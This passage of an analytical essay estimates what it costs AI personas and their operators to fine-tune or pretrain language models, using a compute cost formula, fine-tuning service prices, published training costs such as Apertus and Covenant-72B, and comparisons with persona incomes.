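cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second per GPU × 3,600) × hourly rent

The table assumes 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, and the late-November rent of $2.95 an hour.

| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 125 million tokens | 5.3×10¹⁹ | 36 | $108 |
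| Pretrain a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $12.9 million |
| Train a model with as much computing as Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 347 million | $1.02 billion |

The fine-tuning example is based on Truth Terminal. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Ayrey fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 megabytes of data, and Ayrey says "maybe 500 megabytes". At about four bytes per token, that is 125 million tokens. The $108 pays for one pass over the text, which 16 GPUs could finish in under two and a half hours. Three passes would cost about $320, and one pass over a tenth as much text would cost about $11. In each case, training costs less than a month's rent for a GPU that could run the finished model.

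According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, had the largest known training run. Some newer models may have used more compute, because leading developers often keep their figures private and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

The formula can also help check a claim. Suppose an operator says a persona spent $500 on training its own 70-billion-parameter model. $500 would buy about 170 GPU-hours, enough to train a model of that size on about 580 million tokens. Pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would take over 25,000 times as much compute, so the operator must have fine-tuned somebody else's model.

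Both the rent and the efficiency are uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a GPU's maximum speed and that GPUs cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, the $12.9 million run could cost from $7.6 million to $35 million. The rent also depends on the date. One-year H100 contracts cost as little as $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures quoted by Akash Network, a computing marketplace. At that price, the same run would have cost about $7.4 million.

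### What fine-tuning services charge

An operator can fine-tune a model without renting GPUs, because several companies offer the service for a fee per token. Together AI charges for the tokens in the training data, multiplied by the number of passes over it, plus any tokens used for testing, according to its billing guide. Morph, a competitor, lists Together AI's rates in *Together AI Pricing* (2026). Thinking Machines, an American AI company, lists the rates for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, in *Models & Pricing*. Fireworks AI sells a similar service.

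| Model | Service | Price per million tokens | One pass over 125 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Tinker | $0.737 | $92 |
| Models of 70 to 100 billion parameters | Together AI | $2.90 to $8.00 | $363 to $1,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tinker or Fireworks AI | $4.103 | $513 |
| GLM-5.3 | Tinker or Fireworks AI | $14.58 | $1,820 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tinker | $32.00 | $4,000 |

These totals are approximate because each model divides text into tokens differently. Together AI's price for a model the size of Truth Terminal's is three to nine times the $108 estimate. The gap is wider for Kimi K3.1 Pro, where the formula gives about $160. The formula leaves out the cost of holding all the model's parameters in memory. The price also has to cover idle machines and profit.

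Tinker saves some computing with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, and doesn't need to calculate adjustments to the original weights, which stay unchanged. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, reports that a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, matched the results of full fine-tuning with about two thirds of the computing. Huynh's employer rents out GPUs and competes with Tinker, but he recommends Tinker for occasional jobs and very large models. He warns that LoRA is unsuitable for very large training datasets.

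A persona rarely has that much data. *Lydia's Blog Finetuning Project* describes how Lydia Nottingham, a blogger, used Tinker to train Llama 3.1 70B to write in her style. She used 114 examples and paid 13 cents. The posting account writes about 9 million tokens a year, so training once on a year's posts would cost about $26 at Together AI's lowest rate for a 70-billion-parameter model. Before training on those posts, the operator should check whether the provider of the model that wrote them allows it.

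Together AI normally packs several short examples, such as posts, into one training sequence. If an operator turns this off, the company charges for every example as if it had the maximum length. For 10,000 posts of 50 tokens each and a maximum length of 8,192 tokens, turning off packing would raise the bill at the $2.90 rate from $1.45 to $238.

Almost any persona with a surplus could therefore afford fine-tuning. The streamer with 400 subscribers and an unpaid operator has $697 left each month before tax. One training pass over as much text as Truth Terminal was trained on would cost $363 at Together AI's lowest rate, leaving $334.

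### What a persona gains from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning puts much of a character's voice into the model's weights. An operator who has a copy of those weights can keep the character even if a provider withdraws the closed model it started on.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that Truth Terminal's training text came from conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. So a closed model helped create the character but isn't needed to run it.

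Fine-tuning gives this independence only if the operator keeps the weights. Thinking Machines retired Llama-3.1-70B from Tinker on 12 June 2026, so customers can no longer train or run it there. Nottingham's fine-tuned version ran on Tinker, so she would now need her own copy to use it. Huynh reports that Tinker lets customers export either an adapter or a complete model. An operator who exports only the adapter also needs a copy of the original model to run it.

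Other hosts also withdraw models. Doubleword's *Inkling* says that the company shut down its copy of Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, on 30 October 2026, and recommends one from Nvidia instead. Thinking Machines still sold access to Inkling in November, so a customer could have moved a persona there and kept the same model. A persona that depends on a closed model with a single provider doesn't have that option.

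The operator also has to pay for hosting. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour for a dedicated H200, which has enough memory for a 70-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision. For the daily streamer's 240 hours on air, that is $1,920 a month, compared with $430 for Opus 5.5 with caching. A cheaper rented card would cost about $350 a month, but the operator would have to set it up. Over a year, any of these options costs far more than the fine-tuning.

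A fine-tuned character may also be a worse entertainer. A 70-billion-parameter model that has learned a distinctive style can still be worse than Opus 5.5 at following a game or a complicated conversation. An operator could use both, keeping the fine-tuned model as a backup in case the provider retires Opus 5.5 or suspends the account.

### Published costs of pretraining

The best check on the $12.9 million estimate is Apertus, a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training at 6.74×10²⁴ operations, 7% more than the formula gives. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours instead of the estimated 4.4 million, excluding some failures and downtime. The paper estimates that a repeat would realistically take 4,096 GPUs about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. At $2.95 an hour, the main run would have cost $17.7 million and a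 repeat $26 million. These figures are market equivalents, not what the project paid, because it used a Swiss public supercomputer with a different type of Nvidia chip.

The table adds other models for comparison. The figures for Covenant-72B and Inkling are calculated with the formula from their published sizes and training token counts. Lu and colleagues list the figures for Olmo and GPT-OSS-120B.

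| Model | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 330,000 | $970,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | – | $2.75 million, as published |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.1 million | $6.2 million |
| Apertus 70B, main run | 6 million | $17.7 million |
| Inkling | 7.7 million | $22.7 million |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million, as published |

Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is about half the $1.02 billion in the earlier estimate. Epoch AI assumes that each GPU-hour cost about $2 and that xAI got more useful work out of each GPU, which reduces the total from 347 million GPU-hours to 246 million. At $2.95 an hour, the same run would cost $726 million. Epoch AI warns that its figures rest largely on vague public statements from xAI.

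Covenant-72B was much cheaper to train than Apertus, mainly because it was trained on only 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Still, it suggests that about $1 million of computing would produce a model that performs about as well as a three-year-old one that anyone can already download.

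Its funding is also relevant to a persona with a coin. Contributors trained the model on their own GPUs in return for rewards from Bittensor, a crypto network. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), each of Bittensor's projects divides newly created coins among the people who do the work (41%), those who check it (41%) and the project's owner (18%). An organizer can therefore start a run without paying for all the computing in cash. But contributors with large electricity bills need to be able to sell the coins. Bittensor's coins were worth about $3.4 billion in total in March 2026, and a new persona's memecoin would be much less attractive as pay.

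A small model can cost even less. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, distilled from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. The paper gives their total computing as 2.4×10²² operations, but the stages it lists add up to 4.4×10²². Even that sum is about half what the formula gives, perhaps because the paper counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. By the formula, all three models together would cost about $180,000. A very successful persona could afford this, but free models of similar size are already available, so fine-tuning one of those would usually make more sense.

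### What the estimates leave out

These figures cover only the computing for the final run. A developer also has to pay for experiments, failed runs, data and staff.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a later project that trained the Apertus models further and taught them to handle images. Its logged production runs took about 2 million GPU-hours, but the whole project had an allocation of 9 million, four and a half times as many. The rest covered work such as smaller experiments, testing and post-training, which teaches a model that only continues text to follow instructions. At the same ratio, the whole project behind the $12.9 million run would cost $58 million.

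Similarly, Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. At those shares, a $12.9 million final run would imply total research computing costs of $57 million to $134 million.

A newcomer might spend less on experiments by copying published methods. If so, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. They also attribute about 40% of the computing in MiniMax's final runs to a video model, so the share MiniMax devotes to final runs may not apply to a developer of language models.

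Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at a task, adds a cost that the formula doesn't capture well. The model has to generate many attempts, and Denain and Wu assume that this uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining does. Data could be free or very expensive, depending on whether the developer uses public web text or pays people to write examples. Employing 20 specialists for a year at an assumed $250,000 each would add $5 million in wages.

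### How long a persona would have to save

The table shows how long different levels of income would take to pay for each example if all the money were spent on computing for training.

| Monthly income | Fine-tuning, $108 | Pretraining, $12.9 million | Grok 4's computing, $1.02 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000, the press estimate for Neuro-sama | 12 minutes | 32 months | 213 years |
| $86,000 to $126,000, its estimated average over a year | under an hour | 8.5 to 12.5 years | 680 to 990 years |
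| $11,750, what it has left in an ordinary month | 7 hours | 92 years | 7,300 years |
| $697, the streamer with 400 subscribers | 5 days | 1,540 years | 122,000 years |

The 32-month estimate holds only if every month's income matches the record and nothing is deducted for running costs, wages or tax. If the whole project costs $58 million, paying for it would take 12 years even at that income.

Truth Terminal came much closer on paper, with reported peaks of about $50 million and $66 million. Those are four to five times the cost of the $12.9 million run, and the higher one would also cover a $58 million project. But the sale value may have been much lower. If the private buyer of $21.8 million worth of Fartcoin got a discount of more than 41%, that sale brought in less than $12.9 million.

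Selling on the open market could have been harder. Suppose the $66 million was all in Fartcoin and Truth Terminal sold it into a constant-product pool. To pay out $12.9 million, the pool would have needed to hold about $16 million in money before the sale. GOAT's pool was estimated to hold only about $720,000, though at a time when that coin was worth much less.

Even a persona that could afford to pretrain a model would probably have better uses for the money. Anyone can download Inkling-sized models without paying the tens of millions of dollars it costs to train them. Invested as an endowment earning 4% a year, the $12.9 million would bring in about $43,000 a month, enough to run 11 always-on agents on Opus 5.5 with caching.

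A developer might still pretrain a model for research, or to control exactly what it learns. Lu and colleagues see this control as a main benefit for governments, which may need better support for a local language or have to keep sensitive data within the country. Fine-tuning usually gives enough control for a persona whose appeal is its style.

### Whether money or skill is the tighter limit

Fine-tuning now requires little technical skill. Stanford's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for researchers, says that cloud services such as Tinker need minimal setup, while users of the university's own machines have to schedule jobs and manage the software. The notes for Nottingham's project address her as "you" throughout, which suggests a coding assistant wrote them and perhaps did some of the work. A capable agent might therefore be able to run a small fine-tuning job by itself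 if it had an account and a way to pay.

Choosing the examples and judging the result are harder. The final loss of 0.2336 is described as "excellent" in the notes. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low loss is good, but a model can also achieve it by memorizing its 114 examples. Nottingham read samples and liked them, which is a reasonable test for a personal project. An operator could also post unlabeled replies from the old and new versions in random order and compare the audience's responses.

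For almost every persona, money limits pretraining more than skill does, because few will ever have even $1 million to spend. Skill would matter more for a persona that suddenly became rich, because somebody has to notice problems during the run and know what to try. In the Covenant-72B run, fewer people contributed GPUs than expected, so the team had to change the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Progress stalled late in the run, and the team found that reducing a second learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped.

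Lack of skill can also make training more expensive. At $2.95 an hour each, 4,096 GPUs cost about $290,000 a day, so a team that took a week to notice a serious fault would waste about $2 million.

Skill may soon matter less, because projects such as Apertus publish their methods in detail and coding agents can follow written instructions. But a published method mostly describes what worked on one set of machines, and a new run can fail in ways that nobody has documented. How far an agent could get without experts depends on how often that happens, and a $108 fine-tuning job provides little evidence of how often it does.

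Money and skill can also partly replace each other. An operator with $60 million could hire people who have trained large models, but the persona could then no longer claim to have done it without expert help. Skill can also attract computing power, as it did for Covenant-72B, but its contributors were backing a team with a technical plan, not a popular character.
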